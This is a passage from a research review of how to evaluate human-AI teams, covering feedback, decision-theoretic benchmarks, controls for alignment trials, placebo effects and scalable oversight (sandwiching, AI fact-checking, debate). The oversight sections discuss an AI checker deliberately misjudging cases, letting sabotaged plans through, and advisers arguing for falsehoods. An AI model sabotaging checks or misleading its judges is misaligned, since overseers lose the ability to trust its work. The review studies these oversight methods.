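In the 15-case example, people could beat both partners only after learning how the AI's errors related to their own. Berger and colleagues argue that most experiments left out the conditions that make such learning possible. They checked whether participants in the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis had practice or outcome feedback, which means being told the right answer after each case. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only 10 papers had any condition with outcome feedback.

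Teams that got feedback did somewhat better relative to the better partner alone (g = 0.12) than teams that didn't (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, with g = 0.3 for teams that got feedback (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48) and −0.31 for teams that didn't (−0.48 to −0.11). When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can find out whether to believe them. Without feedback, a plausible explanation may just make a wrong answer more persuasive.

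This is only a correlation, because none of the 74 papers tested feedback by giving it to a random subset of participants. The figure of 0.3 comes from 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. Experiments with feedback may also differ in other ways that help teams, such as using simpler tasks. Berger and colleagues tried to rule this out by adding other features of the experiments to the analysis, and the direction of the effect was the same in all 12 versions. They still say that only an experiment that varies feedback could show that it causes synergy.

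The three experiments with data on individual cases hint at how this might work. Participants learned over time to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only if something in the task indicated when the AI was likely to be right.

If the effect is real, single-session experiments are a poor guide to jobs in which people quickly find out whether they were right, but they may be a better guide to jobs in which people find out late or never. A radiologist may wait months to hear whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour, and a manager who rejects a job applicant may never learn how good the applicant would have been. Staff in such jobs could work with an AI for years and still know little about where it fails.

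### What an ideal decision-maker would have scored

Participants may also have lacked the information they needed to decide well. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people had decided badly in some way. Only 10 of those 39 studies gave participants in at least one condition enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best decision.

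One of their examples is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book a flight that might be delayed. Booking a flight that leaves on time earns 0.5 points and booking a delayed one loses 1. Declining a flight that turns out to be on time loses 0.5, and declining a delayed one earns 0.8. If the chance of a delay is p, the expected scores are

booking: 0.5 − 1.5p
declining: 1.3p − 0.5.

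Declining is therefore better whenever p is above about 36%. Participants who don't know the points might reasonably try to be right as often as possible, and so decline only when a delay is more likely than not. They would book a flight with a 40% chance of delay, and the researchers would count this as a mistake. To estimate p, participants also need to know how often flights are delayed or exactly what the AI's stated confidence refers to, and researchers often don't tell them.

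Hullman and colleagues object to claims that people are biased. Their argument doesn't change the fact that a team scored lower than its AI, but it does limit what we can conclude from that result. People who knew how the task was scored and how often the AI was wrong might not have scored lower. In the hotel task, for example, the researchers had overstated the AI's accuracy.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares the team with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information as the participants, knows how that information relates to the outcomes, and always chooses the option with the highest expected score. On average, no participant in the same experiment can score higher. The better partner alone is the lower benchmark, and the difference between their scores is the most that working together could add.

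The hotel task shows why that distance matters. People could have beaten the AI by 14 points just by using the warnings well, and an ideal decision-maker would have gained at least as much, but the team gained nothing. On another task, the ideal decision-maker might score only 1 point more than the AI. A team that scored slightly below the AI on that task might still have made nearly perfect use of the information it had.

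*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* makes a related distinction for the comparison with people alone. It assumes that people working alone make the best use of what they know, and shows that

team's gain over the person = value of the AI's information − loss from misusing it.

A team may show no gain because the AI adds nothing to what people already know or because people misuse a very informative AI, and the team's score alone can't distinguish the two. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure how much one partner's information could add to the other's decisions. In their experiment, people gained more over working alone when the AI had more information that their own judgments lacked. Developers who want synergy might therefore do better to build an AI that has information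 its users lack than one that is merely more accurate.

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object to the standard itself. Two very inaccurate partners can form a team that beats them both and is still too inaccurate to use. The standard also doesn't account for the size of the gain or the time, training and effort it takes. And researchers can check whether a team meets it only once they know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the AI about the next patient. Ferrario and colleagues would treat a record of beating both partners as one piece of evidence, among others, that a way of working is reliable.

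These are good reasons not to rely on synergy alone, but they don't favor a different control, because a team can also beat unaided people, or the same team with a less aligned AI, by a trivial margin, at great cost and with poor absolute accuracy. For a firm that could hand the whole job to the AI, the AI's solo score is still the right comparison, whether its staff did worse than the AI because they lacked skill or because they lacked feedback. The standard becomes unfair when researchers use it to judge how well people could work with AI in general, because the result depends heavily on what information the experiment gave participants.

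### Teams that beat both partners

Some teams pass the test anyway. Riedl and Weidmann re-analysed the ChatBench data in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (November 2026). In that dataset, 667 people answered exam questions alone and with a chatbot. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama-3.1-8b alone 39%. People with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and people with Llama outperformed people alone, so both kinds of team beat their better partner. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. They call these gains synergy, but the gains are measured against people alone, so they are what this report calls augmentation.

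To find out whether the teams did more than choose well between two answers, Riedl and Weidmann set three benchmarks of increasing difficulty. The best single source is whichever partner has the higher average over all questions, the usual baseline for synergy. A tougher benchmark follows whichever partner is more likely to be right on each particular question. The toughest counts a question as right if either partner would have got it right alone. If the person has a 40% chance on some question and the AI a 30% chance, following the better one gives 40%, while the either-is-right benchmark gives

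1 − (0.6 × 0.7) = 58%.

If the partners' errors are independent, a team that only picks one of its two solo answers can't beat the either-is-right benchmark. To beat it, a team has to find answers that neither partner would have reached alone.

On questions that both partners would probably have got wrong, teams scored 4.6 points higher than they would have by following the better partner on each question (interval 0.9 to 8.1). The statistical model also predicts that people who are unusually good at working with AI, one standard deviation above average, would beat the either-is-right benchmark on these questions by 7.0 points (interval 0.2 to 13.5). This prediction suggests that some people and chatbots work out answers together, but it concerns a hypothetical group and its interval almost reaches zero. The partners' errors also may not be independent, and a chatbot might have improved if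 someone had asked it to try again without adding any ideas.

More direct evidence that people chose well between answers comes from participants who gave a provisional answer before they consulted the chatbot. For questions where only one of the two answers was right, Riedl and Weidmann added the rate at which people kept their own right answers to the rate at which they switched to the AI's right answers. Someone who keeps their own answer 70% of the time, regardless of who is right, would keep 70% of their right answers and adopt 30% of the AI's, for a total of 100%. The actual total was 147%, so people could to some extent tell who was right.

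Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people judged reviews of books or beer, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone. Others saw an AI's answer, its confidence and usually an explanation, but couldn't ask it anything.

| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Law school questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
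| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| Team | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Team's change where the AI was right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Team's change where the AI was wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |

The changes in the last two rows are relative to people alone. The teams beat both partners on all three tasks, but they did worse than people alone on each of the 23 items that the AI got wrong, so all of their gain came from items it got right. If the changes for the book reviews stayed the same and the AI were right only 60% of the time, the team would do slightly worse than people alone (0.6 × 6.3 − 0.4 × 10.9 = −0.6 points). This kind of synergy depends heavily on the AI's error rate. On the law school questions, it may also have depended on which 20 questions the researchers picked, because the team's lead over the better partner was no longer clear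 once the analysis accounted for that choice.

The two data sets differ in their questions and AIs, as well as in whether the AI conversed with people or gave one-way advice, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of conversation on synergy.

People also differ in how well they work with an AI, and in the ChatBench data this ability was only moderately correlated (0.34) with the ability to answer questions alone. People whose messages took more account of what the chatbot knew and needed to know did better with it, but not significantly better alone. A trial that recruits only the best solo performers may therefore miss some of the people who would work best with an AI.

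### A stockroom with an optimisation tool

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found synergy in a game about ordering stock. Sixty-nine people in a classroom experiment decided how much of a product to order in each period, trying to avoid both running out and paying to store unsold goods. Optimisation software, of a kind many companies already use, forecast demand and recommended an order. In some games, a language model also received this recommendation and proposed its own order. The researchers converted profits to a common scale on which higher is better.

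| Who made the orders | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Optimisation tool alone | 0.376 |
| Person with the tool | 0.466 |
| Language model with the tool | 0.482 |
| Language model with the tool and occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |
| Person with the tool and the language model's advice | 0.534 |

People advised by the language model did about 10% better than the model did alone, partly because they sometimes noticed when an order was never going to arrive. The optimisation tool kept counting lost orders as stock on the way, and the language model didn't always catch the mistake. People added nothing when they could only send the model guidance every four periods, so their contribution seems to have depended on having the final say.

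Baek and colleagues call the people with the optimisation tool the "human-only" condition. In this report's terms, that is a control with the usual tools, which makes sense for a stockroom that already has the software. But it means nobody played unaided. The language model was the better partner in this comparison, so the result would change only if unaided people could have beaten 0.482. That seems unlikely, but it is possible because the tool did badly by itself and may have misled some of the people who followed it.

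Baek and colleagues also point out that teams can beat both partners on average without anyone benefiting from teamwork. Suppose half of a group score 60 alone, the other half score 80, and the AI scores 70. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the teams average 75, while people alone and the AI alone both average 70. This counts as synergy, even though no team scores higher than its better member would alone.

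A stricter test compares each person's score when working with the AI to the better of two solo scores, the person's and the AI's. Baek and colleagues couldn't apply this test to individuals because nobody in the experiment played the same game both with and without the language model, but they could calculate a minimum for the share of people who would pass it. For example, if 70% of people would score at or below some level using the better of the two solo options, and only 40% score that low when working with the AI, at least 30% must have gained from the teamwork.

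The minimum was between 30% and 60%, depending on the game. But the average gain by this stricter test was clearly positive in only one of the three games, and in another it was slightly below zero. If those estimates are right, some people in that game must have done worse with the language model's advice than they would have with whichever solo option was better for them.

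## Whether the two AIs can differ in alignment alone

Researchers who compare two versions of an AI don't have to settle which partner would do better alone, but the gap between the two teams measures the effect of alignment only if the AIs are alike in every other way. No developer sells such a pair, so researchers have to find or build the less aligned AI, and every way of doing that also changes something else.

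### Five kinds of less aligned AI

| Less aligned AI | What else usually changes |
| --- | --- |
| Base model, before any post-training | Ability to hold a conversation, accuracy at the first attempt, length and variety of answers |
| Model trained only to be helpful | Refusals |
| Earlier release | Size, training data, knowledge, style |
| Same model under different instructions | Length and tone, and users can talk it out of its role |
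| Model made misaligned on purpose | Quality of the answers, and resemblance to any AI people really use |

A base model has learned only to continue a text, which makes it an awkward partner. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that, after answering a question, three base models kept writing more questions and answers of their own until they reached the length limit. According to *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compared copies of open models from successive stages of post-training, part of the first stage's effect is "learning to answer at all". A team whose chatbot can't do this will perform badly for reasons that have little to do with goals or values.

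Base models are also less reliable. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developer publishes a copy after each stage of training. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model's first answer was right 56% of the time, compared with 93% for a version trained to reason before answering. Given 16 attempts per problem, each model found at least one right answer to 94% or more of the problems, but this is little help to someone who sees only one answer. If researchers called all of post-training "alignment", they would credit alignment with the whole 37-point difference in reliability.

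An interface that asks the base model only to continue text can give it a fairer chance. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), 38 writers wrote short essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The software suggested continuations of the writer's own text, and writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from each model. Only InstructGPT made different people's essays significantly more alike. In a chat window, the base model's rambling might have hidden this difference. The two models still differed in more than alignment, because OpenAI had built that version of InstructGPT on a newer base model than the GPT-3 in the study.

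A model trained only to be helpful is a closer match because it can hold a conversation. It differs mainly in that it rarely refuses dangerous requests, so the two AIs may behave almost identically on a task without any. Finding no difference on such a task would provide little evidence about alignment on other tasks. An earlier release is easier to obtain but, like the older assistant a firm already uses, it differs in many ways besides alignment.

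Giving the same model different instructions keeps its knowledge constant, but the instructions may lose their effect during a conversation. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, instructed chatbots to be more or less eager for a relationship with the user. They simulated users who asked partway through for a different style, such as acting more like a tool. The chatbots' behaviour shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. If real users did this in a trial, they would make the two arms more alike, much as contamination does.

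Using a deliberately misaligned AI as the control makes the difference between the arms easy to detect, but that difference doesn't measure how much further alignment improves an ordinary AI. Suppose teams score 50 with a deliberately misaligned AI, 70 with an ordinary one, and 71 after the developer aligns the ordinary one further. Comparing the best with the worst gives a gain of 21 points, of which the new alignment step produced one. The other 20 measure the harm from misalignment, which matters to someone worried about a bad AI reaching the public. A developer deciding whether to pay for further alignment training needs to know the one-point gain over the ordinary AI.

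### Changing the AI without changing the person's information

In the card game described earlier, alignment is a relation between the AI's confidence and the player's, so researchers can alter it by changing either one. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez got their large differences by biasing the cards, which also changed the players' information. They gained only 0.02 by changing the AI's confidence alone.

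Comparing only rounds that began with the same kind of guess, as the study did, doesn't fully remove the difference in information, because the AI's advice in those rounds still differed between groups. For example, a player might see mostly black cards from a mostly red pile and so guess black. In the least aligned group, this usually happened when the AI's number was lower than the true share of red cards, while in the group whose cards exaggerated the truth, it usually happened when the number was higher. So although both groups had the same AI, players who had guessed wrongly tended to get stronger evidence for the correct answer in the second group.

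The average alignment error, like the maximum error discussed earlier, suggests that a smaller improvement in alignment can't explain the whole gap. The adjustment lowered the average error from 0.0069 to 0.0024, nearly three quarters of the reduction that the exaggerated cards achieved, but it produced a much smaller share of their reduction in wrong guesses.

The same problem would affect a study that sorted people by how well they already agreed with an AI and called the pairs that agreed most aligned, because people who agree with an accurate AI may simply know more.

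### What people believe about the AI

Two identical AIs can also produce different results if people believe different things about them. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022), participants solved word puzzles, sometimes believing that an AI was adapting the puzzles to help them, when in fact there was no AI. They expected to do better with the AI, and afterwards still thought it had helped. Participants with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but this may be because people who are good at puzzles expect to do well.

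Warning people that the AI is bad doesn't seem to prevent this. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) asked 64 people to identify letters shown for a twentieth of a second. They told about half the participants that an AI would improve their performance and the rest that it would worsen it. Both groups expected to do better with the AI, and on average both did, though again no AI was present. The researchers' model of the decisions suggests that people took in information faster when they thought the AI was on.

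The newest of these experiments, reported in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (Von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), found no such gain. In it, 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse and were twice told, falsely, that AI was assisting it. Expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale. A combined measure of speed and accuracy barely changed, from 5.54 to 5.57 and 5.60 bits per second, and ratings of workload and usability didn't differ reliably either. With 28 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. In interviews, however, participants described one of the imaginary AIs as "smoother" and "faster". Belief in an AI clearly raises expectations but affects performance less consistently, so trials that rely on people's impressions are at more risk than trials that score the work.

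A sham AI lets researchers measure the effect of belief separately. With one group that has no AI, one that has a sham AI and one that has a real AI described in the same way,

real − none = (sham − none) + (real − sham).

The first bracket is the effect of thinking one has help, and the second is the effect of what the AI does. Kloft and colleagues point out that a placebo study measures the first and a placebo-controlled study measures the second.

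A trial of alignment needs a different kind of sham, because people in both arms have an AI. If the researchers describe one AI as adapted to the user's values and the other as standard, the descriptions themselves could change what users expect. To measure that effect, the researchers could give two further groups the same pair of AIs with the descriptions swapped. A simpler solution is to describe both AIs identically, so that expectations are equal at the start. The critique *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* applies similar reasoning to an MIT and OpenAI trial of chatbots and wellbeing. In its view, the better control is people who talk to the same chatbot about impersonal subjects, since they get everything except the personal conversation under test. People on a waiting list would be a poor control because they don't talk to a chatbot at all.

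Even when two AIs are described identically, people draw conclusions from how each one behaves. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants whose AI had no memory of their earlier conversations still rated it 13 points more personalised, on a 100-point scale, when it was trying to build a relationship. Blinding is meant to prevent beliefs that come from the researchers. If an aligned AI earns trust by its behaviour and the team does better as a result, that improvement is part of the alignment effect, and a trial shouldn't try to remove it.

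Beliefs about a teammate might also greatly harm a team's performance. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), crews of three flew a virtual spacecraft through a series of rings, with one member controlling the speed and the other two steering. Ten crews consisted entirely of participants. In the other 12, an experimenter who knew the task well controlled the speed, but the researchers introduced this member as "Alice", a state-of-the-art AI. Crews with Alice got through significantly fewer rings (p = 0.0001), and the participants in them worked the controls more and talked less.

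A human expert was doing Alice's job, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain the poor results. The belief that Alice was an AI may explain them, but the crews with Alice also differed from the all-human crews in other ways. Alice had an electronically altered voice, used a monitor instead of a headset, and was trained to behave consistently, which may have made her less responsive than an ordinary teammate. The researchers also ran the two kinds of crew in separate phases instead of assigning people at random. They analyzed only 10 of the 23 all-human crews, compared with 12 of the 13 crews with Alice, mainly because of faulty equipment and missed sessions, so the remaining all-human crews may have been unusually committed.

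Qin and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the AI's limited ability to adapt, which is an odd explanation because their study didn't use an AI. A better test of whether beliefs about the teammate matter would use the same experimenter, voice and screen for every crew, but tell a random half of the crews that their teammate was a person. If those crews did better, an experiment comparing an AI with a human teammate would partly measure the effect of the label. An experiment comparing two AIs would avoid this problem if people believed the same thing about both.

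### Matching the AIs on accuracy

Two AIs can still differ when they have the same description. Most obviously, one may be right more often, but researchers can reduce this difference before the trial starts. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* shows how in a comparison of two training methods. The researchers saved copies of each model during training. When one method produced a better final model, they also picked the copy from that method whose score was closest to the other method's.

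Researchers could test each saved copy alone on questions like those in the team experiment, choose the aligned and less aligned copies with the closest scores, and then test both again on new questions, because the first scores may be close partly by luck. If the scores are still close, a difference between the teams is less likely to come from one AI knowing more.

Two equally accurate AIs can still differ in how easy they are to work with. One may write longer answers, refuse more often, or get different questions wrong. Its confidence may also be a better guide to when it is right. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured this before and after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. On a reading test, one way of calculating the model's confidence improved from 0.06 to 0.35, while another worsened from 0.09 to −0.24, on a scale where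 0 means that confidence is no guide to accuracy. Such a change could help or mislead a person deciding whether to accept an answer, even if the model's accuracy stayed the same.

### Varying alignment in several doses

If a study compares only two AIs, a difference in team results may come from alignment or from some quirk of the less aligned AI. Testing several degrees of alignment lets researchers see whether team results change steadily as alignment increases. A defect in one version is unlikely to produce a steady trend across five versions.

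Kirk and colleagues varied the AI's eagerness for a relationship. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Multiplying the vector by a larger number strengthens the push. They randomly assigned about 2,000 British adults to one of five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (warm and personal), for four weeks of conversations. Simulated requests for a change of style shifted the steered model by less than a quarter of a point.

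People found the AI most engaging at a strength of 0.5, and less so at 1. A trial that tested only two of these strengths could have found that warmth makes an AI more appealing or less appealing, depending on which two the researchers chose. Alignment might work the same way. An AI that follows a person's stated values a little may be a better teammate than one that ignores them or follows them slavishly.

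Testing a trait at several strengths doesn't remove a side effect that grows with the trait. Between strengths of −1 and 1, most of the model's scores on 12 standard tests stayed within 2% to 5% of the original's, but sycophancy was an exception, rising from 37% to 89% over a slightly wider range as the AI became warmer. People who grew attached to the warmer versions may have been responding to the warmth, the sycophancy or both.

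### Changing one training step at a time

Researchers who can train a model can give two copies the same training except for one step. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two copies of Llama-3-8B as shopping assistants. Both learned by the same method from a simulated shopper's preferences. The shopper gave feedback on one copy straight after the conversation, and on the other only after finding out whether the purchase met their needs.

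In an experiment that followed, 200 people each got answers from one of the two assistants. Buying nothing scored 0, buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and buying a suitable one scored up to 1, depending on the price. Right after the conversation, people were about equally satisfied with the two assistants (3.74 and 3.69 out of 5). But those whose assistant had learned from immediate opinions scored −0.16 on average, compared with 0.43 for the others. The two assistants had the same size, knowledge and training method, so the timing of the feedback is by far the best explanation.

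It is harder to say how much of the 0.59 difference is a benefit. The first assistant's average of −0.16 is worse than buying nothing, so it was close to a deliberately bad AI, even if that was unintended. On separate tests of truthfulness, it scored slightly lower than the original model (0.43 against 0.44), while the second assistant scored higher (0.50). Training on immediate opinions also made outcomes worse in simulated shopping. The gap between the two groups of shoppers probably reflects both harm from one kind of feedback and benefit from the other. A third group using the original model would have shown how much each contributed.

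*CollabBench* (2026) compared two trained versions of a model with the original in a small study of 15 people doing simulated household tasks with an AI partner. The first version was rewarded during training for showing empathy and building trust, and the second went through the training without those rewards. Both needed fewer steps than the original to finish the task. People rated the first version as more trustworthy and empathetic than the second, but the two were about equally efficient. Comparing only the first version with the original would have made the empathy rewards look as if they improved efficiency.

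Bhat and Shi used a similar design in their study of a search for gunmen. One AI learned the person's values and differed from the aligned AI only in not adopting them. In the second experiment, people trusted this AI hardly more than one that neither learned nor adopted the values, so adopting them evidently mattered much more for trust than learning them.

Even a single training stage can have unintended effects. When asked to pick a word, the base version of one open model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts. *The One-Word Census* found that after supervised fine-tuning it was the model's most common answer, at 14%, although the word appeared in only 395 of about 2.15 million training examples. The effects also depend on the training examples. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning left one version of Olmo 3 with 38% of the base model's variety of answers.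 Another version, which started from that one and was trained on a broader mix of examples, had 62% after the same stage. Someone brainstorming with the first version would get fewer distinct ideas, and might notice its repetitiveness more easily than its alignment.

### Checking that the difference reached the user

These steps help only if the people in the trial experience the difference that the researchers built. Before their main trial, Kirk and colleagues had 297 people rate conversations with the steered model. Ratings of how warm and personal it was rose steadily with the dose of steering, while ratings of its coherence showed no clear trend. Researchers need both results, because a change in coherence would have given people another reason to prefer one version.

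The difference in alignment was too small in Bhat and Shi's first experiment. The robot started with such a good estimate of people's values that, according to the researchers, there was little left to align. The lack of a gain in trust therefore doesn't show that alignment is useless. Checking how often the aligned and less aligned robots gave different advice would have shown in advance whether the experiment could detect an effect.

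Users don't always have to notice the difference between the two AIs. Shoppers in Liang's study were equally happy with both assistants until they learned what they had bought, so requiring users to tell the assistants apart would have excluded that experiment. For a trait such as honesty, researchers can instead check the AI's statements against the facts.

### What matching removes

The main objection to matching is that it may remove part of the effect. Post-training made Olmo 3 much more likely to give the right answer on the first attempt. To make accuracy equal, a researcher would have to handicap the trained model or give the base model extra attempts, and either would erase the improvement users would notice most. A developer could fairly argue that the purpose of the training was to make the model's knowledge usable.

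The reply is that matched and unmatched comparisons answer different questions. In the invented scores from the start, alignment lowered the AI's own score from 82 to 80 but raised the team's from 70 to 75. Suppose researchers also find a less aligned AI that scores 80 alone, and that teams using it score 69. Then

75 − 70 = (75 − 69) + (69 − 70), or 5 = 6 − 1.

The 5 points are the total effect of the alignment step, including the AI's loss of accuracy. A developer needs this figure to decide whether to release the aligned AI. The 6 points are the effect with accuracy held constant, which matters more to a researcher asking whether alignment makes an AI a better teammate.

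When the comparator is a base model, the two figures could be much further apart, because so much of the total would come from more accurate answers. The split also assumes that the matched AI differs from the original less aligned AI only in accuracy. That is hard to guarantee, so the 6 is less certain than the 5, which comes from directly comparing two randomly assigned groups.

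## Which control fits when people are there to check the AI

Most of the experiments described so far had an answer key, so researchers could measure how well the AI did alone. Other teams exist because nobody is sure how good an AI's work is. They judge, for example, whether a chatbot's answer is true or whether an agent's plan is safe. Developers train new models on these judgments, so a team's mistakes can carry over into the next model.

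People struggle to judge long or difficult work unaided. Amplified oversight, also known as scalable oversight, uses AI to help people check AI, and is meant to keep working even when the AI being checked surpasses them. But the helper AI could also do the checking alone, and researchers disagree about whether the helper alone is a fair baseline.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people and an AI fact-checker judge the same sentences from chatbot answers. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the average rater 75.1%. Leaving every decision to a single rater instead of the AI would have doubled the error rate, from 12.3% to 24.9%, and a model trained on those labels would have learned from the extra mistakes. If people are to stay involved, researchers need to compare the human-AI team with the AI alone to show that people add something.

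The AI's solo score comes from questions with known answers, but overseers need to know how it will do on questions nobody has answered. A good score is weak evidence of that if the AI might misjudge some cases on purpose. Jain and colleagues give this risk of sabotage as one reason to keep people involved. They also argue that people are right by definition about what people want. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) add in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that an AI checker may share blind spots with the AI it is checking.

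Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 plans, 10 of which contain sabotage. An AI passes 970 of the 990 honest plans and catches 2 of the 10 sabotaged ones, so it is right 97.2% of the time. A person passes 900 of the honest plans and catches 7 of the sabotaged ones, so they are right 90.7% of the time. The AI is more accurate, but it lets through eight sabotaged plans, compared with the person's three. The person holds up 90 honest plans, compared with the AI's 20. Which checker is better depends on how much harm a sabotaged plan can do.

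These experiments should therefore also measure how the AI scores alone, even for people who would never rely on it alone. A team that scores lower than the AI may still be worth having, but anyone who defends it should be able to point to errors that the team catches and the AI misses.

### Sandwiching

To study oversight of an AI that knows more than its overseers, researchers need a task on which the AI beats ordinary people but somebody can tell whether it is right. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching" the AI between two groups. Non-experts, who know less than the AI, try to get reliable work out of it without help from experts. The experts then judge how well the non-experts did.

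In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early, simplified version at Anthropic. Non-experts answered two sets of multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that was often wrong. The first set came from school and professional exams (MMLU). The second was about short stories of some 5,000 words (QuALITY), and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

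| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-experts alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Non-experts with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The design compares non-experts using the chatbot with non-experts alone, the chatbot alone, and an expert reference. Using the chatbot raised the non-experts' scores by 18 points on the exams and 28 on the stories, which is augmentation. They also beat the chatbot alone, which is synergy. Nobody expects the team to beat the expert reference, which indicates how far the team still is from good oversight. On the exams, using the chatbot closed 18.2 of the 32.8 points between non-experts and experts, or 55% of the gap. On the stories, it closed 63%.

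The size of the synergy depends on how hard the researchers tried to get good answers from the chatbot alone. The team led by about 18 points on both tasks when the chatbot alone was asked directly. The best prompting method cut that lead to about 10 points by having the chatbot write out its reasoning 20 times and a second model pick the best attempt. A better method might have cut it further. Researchers who use the AI alone as a control have to decide how much effort to put into getting good answers from it, and too little effort will overstate the team's advantage.

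Some features of the experiment make it easier than real oversight. Participants saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers don't. Each task also began with five participants, but Bowman and colleagues dropped one from each because that person did far better alone than the other four (84% on the exams and 89% on the stories). This fits the design, which requires people who know less than the AI, but it also removes the people the AI was least likely to help. Including them would have raised the unaided scores to about 63% and 57%.

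The expert reference scores are also rough. The 90% for the exams is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score, and the 93.5% for the stories comes from people who had no time limit.

An overseer also needs to know when to trust an answer. When the four participants' combined vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Measuring only accuracy would not have revealed this overconfidence, whichever of the three comparisons was used.

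### People, an AI fact-checker and both together

Jain and colleagues tested whether ordinary raters could improve on an AI fact-checker that was already better than they were. The study had no group of experts who were better than the AI, though careful raters had supplied the reference answers. The AI checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. It searched the web, judged each sentence up to 50 times and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed with that verdict.

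The combined arm split the work. When the AI's confidence was above 62%, its verdict stood. The other 280 sentences, 14.6% of the total, went to the raters. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of the raters 71.3%. The gain follows from those figures:

combined accuracy = AI alone + share sent to people × (people's accuracy on that share − AI's accuracy on it)

= 87.7 + 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 89.3%.

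The raters were worse than the AI overall, but they still improved the result because they decided only the cases where the AI was weakest. The 1.6-point gain is probably a slight overestimate, since the researchers chose the 62% cut-off from the cut-offs that worked best on the same sentences.

They then gave raters the AI's search results and the quotations it picked out, but not its reasoning or verdict. These raters' majority vote was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, which brought combined accuracy to 91.3%.

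The evidence may not account for the whole rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The unaided raters in that comparison worked in an earlier round, and the assisted raters came from the same pool, so some of them had practised in between. Practice helped a good deal. In a final round, unaided individual raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first, and the combination reached 90.3% without assistance. By then the evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The second round is a better test of the evidence because assisted and unaided raters worked over the same period. In that round, the evidence raised individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%.

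Earlier work was less encouraging about teams. In OpenAI's 2024 study of CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of other AI output, the model outperformed individual people. But according to Jain and colleagues, it could not help the team outperform the AI alone.

### Debate and its two controls

In a debate, two AIs, or two copies of one, argue for opposite answers and a person judges which is right. Researchers hope each side will expose the other's errors, so the judge can settle a question too hard to answer alone. The control can be a judge who gets no help or one who hears from a single AI.

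The second control is harder to interpret than it looks, because its strength depends on how often the single AI argues for the right answer. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time unaided and 70% after a debate. With a single adviser, they are right 85% of the time when it argues for the truth and 35% when it argues for a falsehood. If researchers assign the adviser's side by tossing a coin, advised judges score

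0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 35 = 60%,

and debate wins by 10 points. If the adviser argues for whatever it thinks is true and is right 80% of the time, they score

0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 35 = 75%,

and debate loses by 5. The debate itself is the same in both cases. The coin-toss adviser resembles the deliberately misaligned AI discussed earlier, and is a sensible control for someone who fears that the AI will try to mislead. For someone choosing between debate and an ordinary helpful chatbot, it makes debate look too good.

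Jain and colleagues included a simple debate in their second round. Raters saw two write-ups by the fact-checker, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. Other raters worked unaided, saw a single write-up with the AI's own verdict, or saw only the evidence.

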